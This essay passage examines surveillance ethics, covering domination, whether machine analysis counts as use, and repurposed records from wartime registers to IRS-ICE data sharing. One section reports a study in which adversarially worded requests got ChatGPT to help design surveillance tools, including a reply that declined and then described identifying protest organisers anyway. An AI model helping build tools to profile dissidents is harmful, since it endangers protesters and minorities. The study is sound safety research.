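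A database can give a government new power even though it can already arrest people, because a legal power is of little use without information. Reiman points out that when Thomas Hobbes defended absolute monarchy in the seventeenth century, crossing England from west to east took about a week. An absolute king of that time probably had less practical ability to intrude on his subjects than a modern American president, whom the constitution restrains.

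### Two states that behave alike

Two hypothetical countries each keep five years of location records for everyone with a phone. Each government opens about 40 people's records a year, always to find a kidnapped person, and never uses the rest. Everyone knows the archives exist, and after decades of good behaviour by both governments, nobody worries about them.

In the first country, an official needs a judge's order to open a record. Independent auditors read the access log, citizens can challenge an order in court, and parliament can close the archive. Officials who break the rules go to prison. In the second country, the president can open any record at any time, for any reason, and no one can stop her. She opens only the 40 because she is decent.

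Suppose a journalist in each country writes an unflattering book about the government. Both meet their sources, publish their books and win prizes, and officials treat them the same way. But the journalist in the second country could do all this only because the president chose to leave her alone. If the book had angered the president, the president could have looked up the names of the journalist's sources that evening, whereas an angry minister in the first country would have had to persuade a judge that the journalist had kidnapped someone.

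On the use view, the two archives don't differ in harm as long as both governments keep behaving well. Republicans say that citizens of the second country are less free throughout. They can say this without claiming that collection is always harmful, because the first country collects just as much. On their account, the harm depends on who controls the archive, not on collection alone or on how the information is used.

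Republicans disagree about how much control citizens need. Pettit thinks it can be enough for them to elect representatives and be able to contest decisions that go against their common interests. Roberts wants them to take part in making the rules. Secrecy is a serious problem on either view. Roberts describes a secret blacklist of 3,200 workers kept by British construction companies. Because the public did not know about the list, it had no say in whether companies could keep one or on what terms. If the first country hid its archive from voters and let a few judges supervise it, Roberts would probably think its citizens were dominated too, however conscientious the judges were.

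### Odds or power

A defender of the use view can say that the second country seems worse only because its good behaviour is less likely to last. Presidents can lose their tempers, and each is eventually replaced. On this reply, domination is just the chance of future misuse. The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom Roberts quotes, similarly argues that liberals who care about freedom from interference should also care how secure it is. They could then object to the second country without adopting a new idea of freedom.

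To test this reply, suppose that in both countries a citizen has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an official misusing her records. In the first country, this requires a corrupt minister, a corrupt judge and a careless auditor at the same time, while in the second it requires only that the president be in a bad mood. The expected harm is equal, so on the use view citizens of the two countries have equally strong complaints. If the president were more reliable than the judges, the use view would even favour the president's country.

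Republicans answer that the likelihood of interference is the wrong thing to measure. Roberts quotes Duncan Ivison, who holds that the "bare potential" for arbitrary interference is enough to make a person unfree. Suppose one house has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being destroyed by a landslide, and another has the same chance of being knocked down by a neighbour who has the legal right to do so whenever he likes. The second owner has a complaint that the first does not, because she lives in her house by her neighbour's permission. As Danaher notes, Pettit excludes the weather from the kinds of domination that matter politically because it isn't an agent.

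This is a good answer, but "bare potential" covers too much. Any stranger on a railway platform could push you under a train. Republicans can reply that the law would punish him, but the judges, auditors and members of parliament in the first country could decide together to ignore the law. Its citizens therefore also depend on goodwill, though on that of many more people. If the bare possibility of abuse makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. If citizens are protected because so many officials are unlikely to turn bad together, then the argument again depends on how likely abuse is.

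A republican would do better to treat domination as a matter of degree. In the first country, no one person can decide to have the journalist watched, and she can go to court herself. In the second, one person can decide alone, and she has no way to resist. That difference remains even if she is equally likely to be watched in both countries, though it is less absolute than Ivison's phrase suggests.

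It can also be hard to say whose will people are subject to. Hoye and Monaghan describe surveillance power as "functionally agentless", because so many overlapping and secretive bodies hold the data that no single one matters much. If so, pervasive surveillance might be more like the landslide than the neighbour. Danaher doubts this, noting that Pettit allows for groups that act as agents. The American number-plate network, which police in thousands of towns can search, suggests that drivers may instead be subject to a great many agents, each with a little power over them.

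### The perfectly checked state

Königs imagines a state with checks and balances so strong that they remove all risk of misuse. If citizens control those checks, nobody in that state has unchecked power over them, so republicans can't object to its archive on grounds of domination. Republicans therefore have to concede to Königs that domination doesn't show that collecting data is objectionable in itself. They can add that the citizens must really control the checks. Roberts would still object if a wise founder had designed the checks and nobody could now alter them.

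Benn and Reiman could hold out longer against the view that an unused archive is harmless. Benn could object that a secret archive deceives citizens about their situation, however well the state behaves. Announcing the archive would mostly answer that complaint, but citizens would then know that they were visible, which is what Reiman feared most. Reiman could also say that keeping a file on every innocent person insults them all. That objection is weaker if the citizens voted for the archive themselves, much as the smoker's friends don't insult him by taking his cigarettes.

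In Königs's argument, the checks matter only because they remove the risk. Suppose we took them away and gave the archive to a saint whose character made misuse just as impossible. No court could stop her from reading anyone's records or ruining anyone she liked, but she never would. Königs has to accept that her subjects would have no more cause for complaint than the citizens of his original state. Many people who welcomed the original state would hesitate at this one. Königs could attribute their hesitation to experience with real rulers, as he does with his own unease about collection, but he would then be explaining away a second intuition in the same way.

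Königs objects to human access in itself, so he can't agree with Doyle that secret watching is innocent when nothing comes of it. But his objection applies only to the records the saint opens, so her subjects couldn't use it to complain about the millions she could open but doesn't.

The disagreement also affects what people should demand from a real government. If the only problem is the risk of misuse, they could accept either more carefully chosen officials or an independent court, whichever reduced that risk more. Republicans would insist on the court, because better officials would still leave the public dependent on their goodwill.

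## Whether analysis by a machine already counts as use

If nobody opens an archive, its owner holds information without using it. The case is less clear if software goes through the archive every night, summarising each person's messages and estimating their health, debts and politics. No official has seen the results and nothing has happened to anyone, but the owner now has information about people that nobody had written down the day before. Anyone who thinks that harm depends on use has to decide whether this analysis counts as use.

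### Posner's computer

In December 2005, Judge Richard Posner defended data mining by American intelligence agencies in a Washington Post article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient. He said the agencies gather so much data that computers must first search it for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. He thought this search even protects privacy, because it keeps officers from reading most of the material. The legal scholar Daniel Solove reproduces Posner's reasoning on his blog, TeachPrivacy.

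Posner completed the argument in testimony for Congress, *How to Make Warrantless Electronic Surveillance Accountable Without Endangering National Security* (2006). People object to strangers listening to their conversations, he wrote, mainly because they fear how the strangers might use what they hear. So he proposed letting the agencies search widely while making it a serious crime to use the results for anything except national security.

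Solove objected that on this reasoning the government could put cameras in every home, provided that only computers watched. He also accused Posner of inconsistency, because Posner had held in a 2004 case about hospital records that disclosing a redacted medical record could invade a patient's privacy even if nobody could ever learn whose it was. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Solove suggested, since Posner seems to have thought that privacy depends on whether a person reads the information. Someone reads the redacted record without knowing the patient's name, whereas no human reads the named messages that the computer handles.

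Königs and Macnish take a similar view, but their test is "semantic understanding" rather than sentience. Both hold that access by humans differs significantly from access by entities that lack such understanding, and Königs includes intelligent systems among these. Sentience is the ability to feel, while semantic understanding is the ability to grasp what a message says. The difference hardly mattered for the search programs of 2005, which had neither. A program that searched for the word "bomb", for example, could not tell a threat from a bad film review.

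But even simple programs could do more than discard irrelevant messages. Posner described how the NSA could start from a suspect's phone number, find the numbers in most frequent contact with it, then repeat the search for each of those numbers. This traces a possible terrorist network without anyone listening to a call. If your plumber's brother is the suspect, the software may produce a new claim about you, that you are two steps from a terrorist, before anyone has read it.

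### When software can explain what it found

A language model can tell a threat from a film review, summarise both and answer questions about the people who wrote them. Philosophers dispute whether this amounts to understanding. *Would you mind being watched by machines* (2025) presents an argument that would make the dispute irrelevant. If a machine that analyses people's data understands it, the machine has breached their privacy. If it doesn't, a human must complete the analysis, which also breaches their privacy.

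Both halves of this dilemma are open to doubt. When a human completes the analysis, he reads only what the software has picked out, which Posner called a tiny percentage of communications, and everyone else's messages remain unread. Sometimes no human completes it. In a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference on how to do the most good, Ben Garfinkel described face recognition cameras in some Chinese provinces that identify jaywalkers and fine them automatically. The pedestrian has to pay even though the camera doesn't understand jaywalking and no official looks at the picture. A fine is plainly a use of the information, so this example doesn't count against the view that the harm depends on use.

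The other half depends on the assumption that a machine would invade your privacy by understanding your messages. Königs's objection to access is based partly on how exposed or humiliated people feel when others learn their secrets. Humiliation normally requires someone whose opinion of you could change, and a model might understand a sentence without having any opinion of its author. Someone could therefore accept that language models understand what they process and still deny that they are witnesses. Posner's test of sentience seems better here than the test of semantic understanding.

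Posner's practical claim, that sifting keeps private material from human readers, has held up less well. Suppose a woman has told only her sister about a miscarriage, in a message. In 2005 an employer searching her messages would have had to guess the right search term and then read the results. Now he can ask a language model whether anything is troubling her and get a one-sentence answer. He can learn about the miscarriage without opening a message, and that is still access. Counting the messages officials open will therefore understate how much they know.

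Companies also have more reason to run such analysis now. Google once scanned people's Gmail messages to choose advertisements but later stopped. Schneier thinks this was almost certainly because keywords revealed too little to be useful. He expects companies to start analyzing people's conversations again now that software can interpret them.

### One query, step by step

Suppose a police force has a month of messages from a city of a million people, and an official types, "Find people likely to attend Saturday's protest."

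1. The software turns the question into signs to look for, such as mentions of the march, offers of lifts or requests for a babysitter on Saturday.
2. It searches everyone's messages and gathers those that match.
3. A language model goes through the matches for each person and writes an assessment, such as "Probably attending; has asked her sister to mind the children."
4. The software gives each person a score and ranks them.
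5. It cuts off the list at 200 names.
6. The official reads the list.
7. Officers phone the people on it and warn them to stay at home.

New information about the woman first appears at step 3. She never wrote that she would attend. A patient reader might have guessed it from clues in her messages, but no statement about her plans existed until the model wrote its assessment.

The official chose to ask the question, but that choice was not about anyone in particular. The cut-off at step 5 is the first decision that separates one resident from another, and perhaps nobody at the police station made it, because 200 was the software's default. Without the cut-off, officers would start at the top of the ranking and stop when they ran out of time, so the scores would still determine who got a call.

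No human looks at anything until step 6, and even then only at a list. If the software texted the warnings itself, no human would need to look at all.

The list may also be badly wrong. Suppose 2,000 residents plan to attend, and the model flags 80% of them along with 1% of everybody else. That makes 1,600 future protesters and 9,980 people who will stay at home, so about six in seven of those flagged are mistakes. Ranking them may put the surer cases at the top, but it can't correct a confident error. Posner dismissed complaints about false positives, arguing that intelligence work is a search for a needle in a haystack. But in the system he described, officers read the flagged messages before they began an investigation. If officials act directly on the list, nobody catches the mistakes. These mistakes are also a problem for the view that the harm lies in access. An official who reads that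 a man plans to march, when he doesn't, has learned nothing true about him, but the man still gets the phone call.

Where use begins depends on what the word means.

| What counts as use | Where it begins | Whose information has someone used? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching messages for a purpose | Step 2 | All million residents' |
| Producing a new claim about a person | Step 3 | That of everyone the model assesses |
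| Singling a person out | Step 5 | That of the 200 people listed |
| An official learning the result | Step 6 | That of the 200 people listed |
| Acting toward a person | Step 7 | That of the people whom officers phone |

If use means a decision or action toward people, it begins at step 5 if putting someone on a list counts as a decision toward them, and otherwise at step 7. Under a rule that counted only step 7 as use, the police could run the query every night, keep all the lists and truthfully report that they had never used anyone's messages.

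Some official descriptions of data processing separate analysis from use. In 2016, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission divided the life cycle of big data into collection, compilation, analysis and use. Sheri Pan (2016), in *Get to Know Me*, objects that privacy law concentrates on what organisations do with their inferences and neglects the act of inferring. She argues that drawing conclusions about people can harm their privacy and autonomy "even if the conclusions are never used". One of her examples is the retailer Target, which could predict from a customer's purchases whether she was pregnant and in which trimester. If the prediction stayed in a database that nobody consulted, it is hard to say who had learned of her pregnancy. But any employee who searched for the prediction could find it, though she had never told Target she was pregnant.

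This is a good reason to count step 3 as use, at least when the software keeps its assessment and attaches a name to it. But a faster machine makes that distinction matter less too. If police with the archive and a good model can repeat the query in a minute, they are in nearly the same position as police who kept the list, so deleting it does little for the people on it. Someone who worries about unused power will conclude that the archive was the problem all along. One can reply that an official still has to run the query, so a law could require a judge's approval first. Such a law would restrict analysis whether or not we call it a use.

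In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over data analysis. According to reporting that Yank-Jacobs cites, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' GPS movements, card transactions and Google searches. Anthropic made it a condition of the contract that the government would not use Claude for domestic surveillance. Phones, banks and search engines produce such data whether or not Claude analyses it, so Anthropic's condition concerned what happens after collection.

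### Sensitive conclusions from ordinary data

Many privacy laws give extra protection to certain kinds of data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives it to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, among others. A message asking a sister to babysit fits none of these categories, but in the protest query the system infers the writer's politics from it.

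Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that special legal protection for sensitive data is unworkable because machine learning can infer sensitive facts from most ordinary data. If the law ignores these inferences, companies can use ordinary data as a proxy for sensitive data. If the law also protects any data that permit such inferences, as many privacy laws do, nearly all personal data become sensitive and most organisations are breaking the law. Solove concludes that the law should look at harm and risk instead of the nature of the data.

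Classifying the data more carefully would not solve this problem, because even experts can't always tell what a dataset might reveal. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls this deep opacity and argues that it undermines informed consent. The retina scans turned out to show heart risk, and researchers similarly found early signs of potentially fatal conditions in premature babies' routine readings, most of which hospitals used to discard. Other data may just as unexpectedly reveal someone's politics or sexual preferences.

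Solove's argument supports use limits only in part, although his title suggests the use view. The argument counts against collection limits that depend on the kind of data, such as a ban on recording religion, and equally against use limits of the same form, because an employer who may not consider religion can consider shopping habits that stand in for it. If almost any record can reveal almost anything, people also have more reason to limit how much others record about them. Solove wants protection in proportion to the harm and risk of "data collection, use, and transfer", which leaves room for limits at each stage.

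In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) think that Solove and others overestimate AI. They reject the assumption that AI can infer "everything from everything" and accuse developers of forcing complicated concepts to fit whatever data are convenient. For example, software that analyses video interviews to infer whether someone is employable may measure something much narrower. By contrast, AI's success in predicting protein structures built on a century of scientific knowledge about proteins.

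This is a useful warning about reading character from faces, but it is less reassuring about messages, in which people often say what they are planning. A poor inference can also do harm, as it does to the man who wanted to go fishing. Engelmann and Nissenbaum do agree with Solove that rules based only on the kind of data fail. They prefer Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which also considers who shares the information with whom and for what purpose. A woman who writes to her sister about childcare expects the message to stay in the family. On this theory, the wrong may therefore have happened when her message reached the police, before step 1.

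Pan builds contextual integrity into a test for harmful analysis. Under this test, an algorithm violates privacy and autonomy if it relies on an unexpected correlation, infers something particularly sensitive and breaches the norms of the context. Because all three conditions must hold, the test gives an odd result for the protest query. It might condemn the inference from a babysitting request but not the inference from a message reading "See you at the march", because the second correlation is expected. Pan could object to the police obtaining the second message, but that would be an objection to collection rather than analysis.

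Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* proposes regulating the capacity to make inferences as well as the data, partly through enforceable impact assessments. This capacity is difficult to regulate because a general-purpose model uses much the same one to summarise a sales meeting as to profile a dissident.

### Asking a chatbot to design the system

The police in the example already had the software for their query. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) tested whether a consumer chatbot would help someone build surveillance tools. The 110 requests covered seven categories, including camera networks, profiles of individuals, inferences about private attributes and automated monitoring with little human review. Half stated the task in plain language, and half were worded to get around the model's safeguards. Hussain sent each request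 through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, in a new session without logging in. One person judged whether each answer gave substantive help.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 40 of the 55 adversarial requests and 33 of the 55 plain ones, or 73 of 110 overall, so users could often get help without tricks. It helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with those about disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Some answers included a refusal that changed little. In response to one plain request about suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how surveillance systems would identify organisers and map their networks.

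These figures describe Hussain's set of requests, and the study was not designed to estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The website does not disclose which version of the model gave the answers. Two other AI models also judged the answers and agreed with the human's verdict on 85–95% of them, depending on the model and its instructions. The yes-or-no verdicts do not distinguish a vague outline from a working design, and Hussain did not compare the answers with what a web search would find. A skilled engineer might gain little from the answers, but someone less skilled could gain more, because the chatbot gathers scattered technical information and adapts it to the task.

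Most of the requests contained no information about a real person, so ChatGPT's answers were not themselves surveillance. Many of the requests were also dual-use. The same face recognition design can unlock a phone or track a demonstrator, and the chatbot cannot determine which the user intends. The study matters to the use view because it suggests that more people could turn an archive into a list of names. Use limits would work only if they applied to small companies and local officials as well as the few agencies that once had the necessary engineers. Some users have already asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI banned their accounts, which it linked to China, in February 2025.

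### The sniffer dog

Garfinkel hopes that machine analysis could reduce prying. He imagines a police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb. Without tools, the officer must either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and risk an explosion. With a sniffer dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is never wrong, the officer learns nothing about innocent people except that they have no bomb. The owner can also see the dog and hear whether it barks, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

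Software could similarly screen data before officials see it. It could flag the few records that matter, or blur faces in police body camera footage before anyone watches it. It would also remove some temptations to misuse data for personal reasons. Garfinkel mentions that NSA employees looked up partners and former partners often enough to have a name for it, LoveInt. Some cryptographic methods could let investigators answer a question without collecting readable records.

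Posner claimed that sifting by machine cannot invade privacy. Garfinkel claims, more carefully, that it can protect privacy under certain conditions. The software must be accurate and keep reliable logs of what it did. People must know its error rate so they can argue about how many false alarms are too many. Outsiders must also be able to check that officials are running the procedure the public approved.

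Language models make some of these conditions harder to meet. Unlike a dog trained to find explosives, a model that can find bomb threats in messages can also find affairs, so someone other than the user would have to restrict it to the approved question. Garfinkel also argued that software is easier to inspect than a human brain because people can often read its source code. But the code reveals much less about the neural networks behind today's AI. Müller notes that even the programmers cannot really explain how these networks arrive at the patterns they learn. Testing can still measure how often such a system is wrong, provided that the tests resemble the cases it will meet.

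The protest query could satisfy almost all of these conditions if the model were perfectly accurate, the logs were complete, and the official saw 200 correct names and no private messages. It would then involve far less prying than sending informers to meetings, yet be more effective at keeping people from protesting. It might still lack the public's approval, which depends on people knowing that the police ask such questions. Unlike the owner of a bag, who can hear the dog bark, a woman whom the software ranked 201st would never find out that it had assessed her.

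## How information gathered for one purpose comes to serve another

Repurposing means using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. For example, a messaging company stores people's messages to deliver them, but the police might use them to rank likely protesters. A new government may inherit the records, a new law may allow access to them, or an emergency may seem to justify using them. Somebody may also sell, seize or leak them.

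Using information for a new purpose can do good. Togo's phone companies logged calls to run their networks, and the government later used the logs to find people who needed money. But people who hand over information can judge only the purposes they know about, and they might never have accepted a later one.

### Two wartime registers

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a register of their residents for everyday administration, and it recorded each person's religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to report for registration. Dutch civil servants marked Jewish residents' files and drew up lists, which the Germans used to find people for deportation. Roughly three quarters of the approximately 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

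The registers can't explain all of that difference. The SS had more power in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France, and the flat, crowded country offered few places to hide. Most Jews also registered themselves in 1941, although they had a strong reason to obey, since officials could check existing files for missing names. Members of the Dutch resistance thought the files mattered. In March 1943 a group disguised as policemen got into Amsterdam's registry and set fire to it, but destroyed only about 15% of the cards. The Germans later shot twelve of those involved.

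In the United States, census records were put to a new use without any change of government. The Census Bureau counted the population in 1940 and promised to keep individual answers confidential. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the bureau supplied counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, down to city blocks. The Army used such counts to plan the removal of about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast to camps. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which suspended the confidentiality of census answers. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later found documents showing that in 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington, D.C., area.

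The block counts named nobody, so the Census Bureau could supply them without breaking its promise of confidentiality, but they still showed the Army where Japanese Americans lived. Adding random noise to the counts, as researchers did with phone data from disasters, would have hidden any single resident but not a neighbourhood with hundreds of Japanese Americans.

### Phone data in the pandemic

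In an emergency, governments can repurpose an existing system within weeks. During the Covid pandemic, Königs recounts, Taiwan's government worked with phone companies to build a "digital fence" that alerted the authorities when someone left their place of mandatory quarantine. He uses the case to show that a democracy quickly found a way to restrict people's freedom of movement using phone location data, but leaves open whether the restrictions were justified.

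In March 2020 Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. Ministers said that only contact tracers would use the data. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined the scheme. That month a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code and had already done so in a murder investigation.

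The code was older than the app, so the police needed no new power. The minister who gave the original assurance said he had not thought of the code at the time. He may well have been sincere, but people had joined the scheme relying on a promise that was false when he made it. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder and terrorism.

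### Seized, sold and stolen

In Afghanistan, American forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs to identify insurgents and to check the identities of soldiers and police officers. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured some of the handheld scanners and gained control of government databases. Afghans who had worked for the old government or for foreign forces feared that the Taliban would use the records to identify them. There is little public evidence of how many of the records the Taliban could read or how much they used them. In 2022 German security researchers bought used American military scanners on eBay and found that one still held the names, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

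Companies also sell data deliberately. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, was sending users' locations to the data broker X-Mode. The app needed the locations to work out prayer times and the direction of Mecca. X-Mode sold location data to US military contractors. Muslim Pro ended its relationship with the broker after the report, but its users could not find out what anyone had done with their location data.

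The worst leaks expose things that people have told almost nobody. Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, kept therapists' notes on about 33,000 patients. A hacker copied the database, and in 2020 patients began getting emails that demanded about €200 each to keep their notes private. The clinics had collected the notes to treat patients, and neither the clinics nor the state had decided to use them for anything else.

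The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues in *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that AI makes it more common for data gathered for one purpose to be used for another. He says a company needs data about many people to make inferences about one of them, and can then sell the data to others who want to make different inferences. He concludes that data "never stays limited to any innocent or well-intentioned purpose".

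These cases don't show that information never keeps to its original purpose, because people remember the archives that went wrong and rarely write about the ones that didn't. To get a rate, we would need to know how many archives exist and how many have changed purpose. The cases do show that repurposing takes many forms, and that a safeguard against one may be useless against another. A strict law on police access would not have protected Vastaamo's patients, and good encryption would not have stopped Congress from changing the census law.

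### Tax records and deportation

Since 2025, the US government has tried to use tax and health records on a large scale to find people it wants to deport. Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax. They can't get a Social Security number, so they file under a separate tax number, and they give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their address when they file.

A 1976 law makes tax records confidential by default, as Edwards (2026) explained for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal and White House efforts to harass people on an "enemies list". One exception lets officials investigating a non-tax crime request certain information, but they must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the legal basis for the investigation and the reasons the information may be relevant.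 Only officials working personally on the case may use what they receive. For years the IRS read this exception narrowly. In its manual, the IRS said that requests for addresses alone were invalid, and in 2017 it said it had no authority to share tax data with ICE, the federal deportation agency.

In April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, agreed on a procedure for sharing the addresses of people under criminal investigation after a final order of removal. The Treasury said this would help secure the country's borders. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* that the acting IRS commissioner resigned in protest, and Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026) reports that other officials also quit.

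ICE then requested up to 1.28 million addresses from the IRS. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, so that the government could open files only on people it had already identified. But the IRS accepted any request with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the number was not a real ZIP code (Raymond, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, 2026). The IRS had given ICE 47,289 records by the time District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped the sharing in November 2025. In February 2026, she found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times (Fortune, *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times*, 2026).

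The Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a press release from a group that filed a brief against the sharing, adds that ICE named the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million requests. One person can't have personally worked on that many investigations. The agencies processed a list under an exception meant for investigators who already had a suspect.

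On 24 February 2026 the appeals court refused to block the agreement itself, because the 1976 law lets the IRS give out an address in response to a valid request. On 8 September it upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order, which concerned what the IRS had actually done. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". While the case continues, the IRS may not use that procedure or make further disclosures without notifying the court. ICE can still submit valid requests under the 1976 law. Judges in another appeals court suggested at a hearing that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

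### Copies of the Medicaid files

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. More than 20 states sued to keep ICE from using Medicaid records for deportations, and they won only in part. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that health officials could lawfully share with ICE some details of immigrants without lawful status in those states, including their home addresses, dates of birth and immigration status.

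Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that health officials sent ICE far more data in January 2026 than the ruling allowed. One file on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens, and another held data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. ICE shared data from these transfers with Palantir, a data analytics company that runs an app showing agents the addresses of people they may deport. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May.

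In July the government admitted that health officials had accidentally sent ICE the larger file again. ICE deleted it and said that nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a broader search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to be sure every copy had been found. When the states asked whether Palantir had purged the data, the government answered that ICE had shared the file over a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was gone from the chat, which did not address any copy Palantir might have saved.

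Chhabria has since ordered 22 states and the government to agree on the scope of his injunction. He was unsure how it should apply to people who have temporary protection because they arrived as children, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

Other judges have disagreed about similar plans. In June 2026 one temporarily barred Tennessee from telling immigration authorities about several hundred immigrant children whom a healthcare programme helps with illness or disability (ABC News, *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now*, 2026). A judge in New York refused to stop the federal health department from sharing aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS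 Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). On that reasoning, the nonprofits had to show that harm would follow from the transfer, beyond the transfer itself. The appeals court in the first tax case was more receptive to arguments about risk, and held that immigrants with deportation orders could probably sue before the IRS had shared anything, because they were likely enough to become targets.

### Democratic decay

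Both federal programmes began under an elected government, and courts have restrained them. Königs worries about what happens when elections and courts stop working properly. He thinks a state's right to enforce its laws depends on its democratic procedures. If those procedures decay, the state loses that right but keeps the cameras, databases and records, so surveillance that had a legitimate purpose comes to serve an illegitimate one. If the country becomes a tyranny, officials can use the same records to pursue dissidents and persecute minorities. Königs considers the risk of such decay "more palpable than ever".

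His argument is about a possibility, and it needs numbers before anyone can weigh it against the benefits of an archive. A simple model of the expected harm is

$$H = P \times N \times h$$

Here *P* is the chance of a hostile turn, *N* is the number of records it exposes and *h* is the average harm per record. If the chance of a turn is *q* in any one year, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

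$$P = 1-(1-q)^T$$

Suppose a city of a million people starts logging everyone's movements, and each record covers one person's movements for one year. In this example, with invented numbers, the chance of a hostile turn is 2% a year and each exposed record does £10 of harm on average, with most people suffering none and a few losing their jobs or their freedom. Over 30 years, the chance of a hostile turn is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

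| | Keep everything | Delete after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hostile turn within 30 years | 45% | 45% |
| Most years of records a turn could expose | 30 | 1 |
| Average years exposed, if a turn comes | 14 | 1 |
| Expected number of records exposed | 6.4 million | 0.45 million |
| Expected harm | £64 million | £4.5 million |

Deleting the information doesn't make the turn less likely, but it cuts the expected harm by a factor of 14. The result depends heavily on *q*, the annual chance of a turn, which nobody knows. If *q* is half a percent, the chance of a turn within 30 years falls to 14%.

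The model probably overstates the benefit of deletion, because it counts every year of records as equally harmful. One year of movements shows where someone lives, works and worships, and a second year mostly repeats the same information. If 14 years of records did only twice the harm of one year, deletion would halve the expected harm.

The sensors also remain, so a hostile government could cancel the deletion rule on its first day and have a full year of new records by its first anniversary. Deletion protects records of what people did before that government took power. People can at least leave their phones at home once it is in power, but they can't undo having attended a meeting ten years ago under a government that didn't mind. To protect people under the hostile government as well, the city would have to take down the cameras.

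Königs adds in a footnote that surveillance data may make it easier to establish a tyranny, because its founders can look up who their opponents are. In that case *q*, the yearly chance of a turn to tyranny, depends on what the city collects. If the archive raised *q* from 2% to 3%, the chance of a turn within 30 years would rise from 45% to about 60%.

The risk of a hostile turn also differs from person to person. Most American taxpayers had little to fear from the agreement between the IRS and ICE, but for an immigrant with a deportation order it was a hostile turn, and it took only a new policy under an elected president. A single *q* for the whole population misses this difference. The people most exposed are often those whom an ordinary change of government could turn into targets, so their yearly risk of a hostile turn may be well above the yearly risk of a coup or an invasion.

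### What deletion could have protected

Early deletion would have helped in some of the real cases much more than in others.

| Records | Would early deletion have helped? | What else might have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch population registers | Hardly, because officials needed a current list of residents | Leaving out religion |
| 1940 US census | Yes for names, but not for totals already compiled | Not compiling totals by ancestry for small areas |
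| TraceTogether | A little, but phones already erased contacts after 25 days | Barring the police from the start |
| Vastaamo's therapy notes | Yes for former patients | Better security |
| IRS addresses | Hardly, because the IRS needs current addresses | Checking each request individually |

Deletion works best on histories, such as location logs, whose older entries soon lose their value for the original purpose. It offers little protection when an agency must keep a list up to date. The German occupiers of the Netherlands needed only a name, an address and a religion for each person. *N* can therefore be small while *h* is enormous, and what a record contains may matter more than how long anyone keeps it.

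Another weakness of the model is that it assumes deleted records are gone. In the Medicaid case, ICE could not promise that about a file it was trying to delete under court supervision. When many agencies and contractors can copy a database, copies will probably remain after its official deletion date.

### Present use and future use

The harm in these cases came largely from what people did with the records, or from fear of what they would do. Repurposing therefore refutes only a careless version of the moral claim that harm depends on use, namely that an archive is harmless as long as its current owner uses it well. A defender of the claim can widen it to include every later use by anyone who gets hold of the records.

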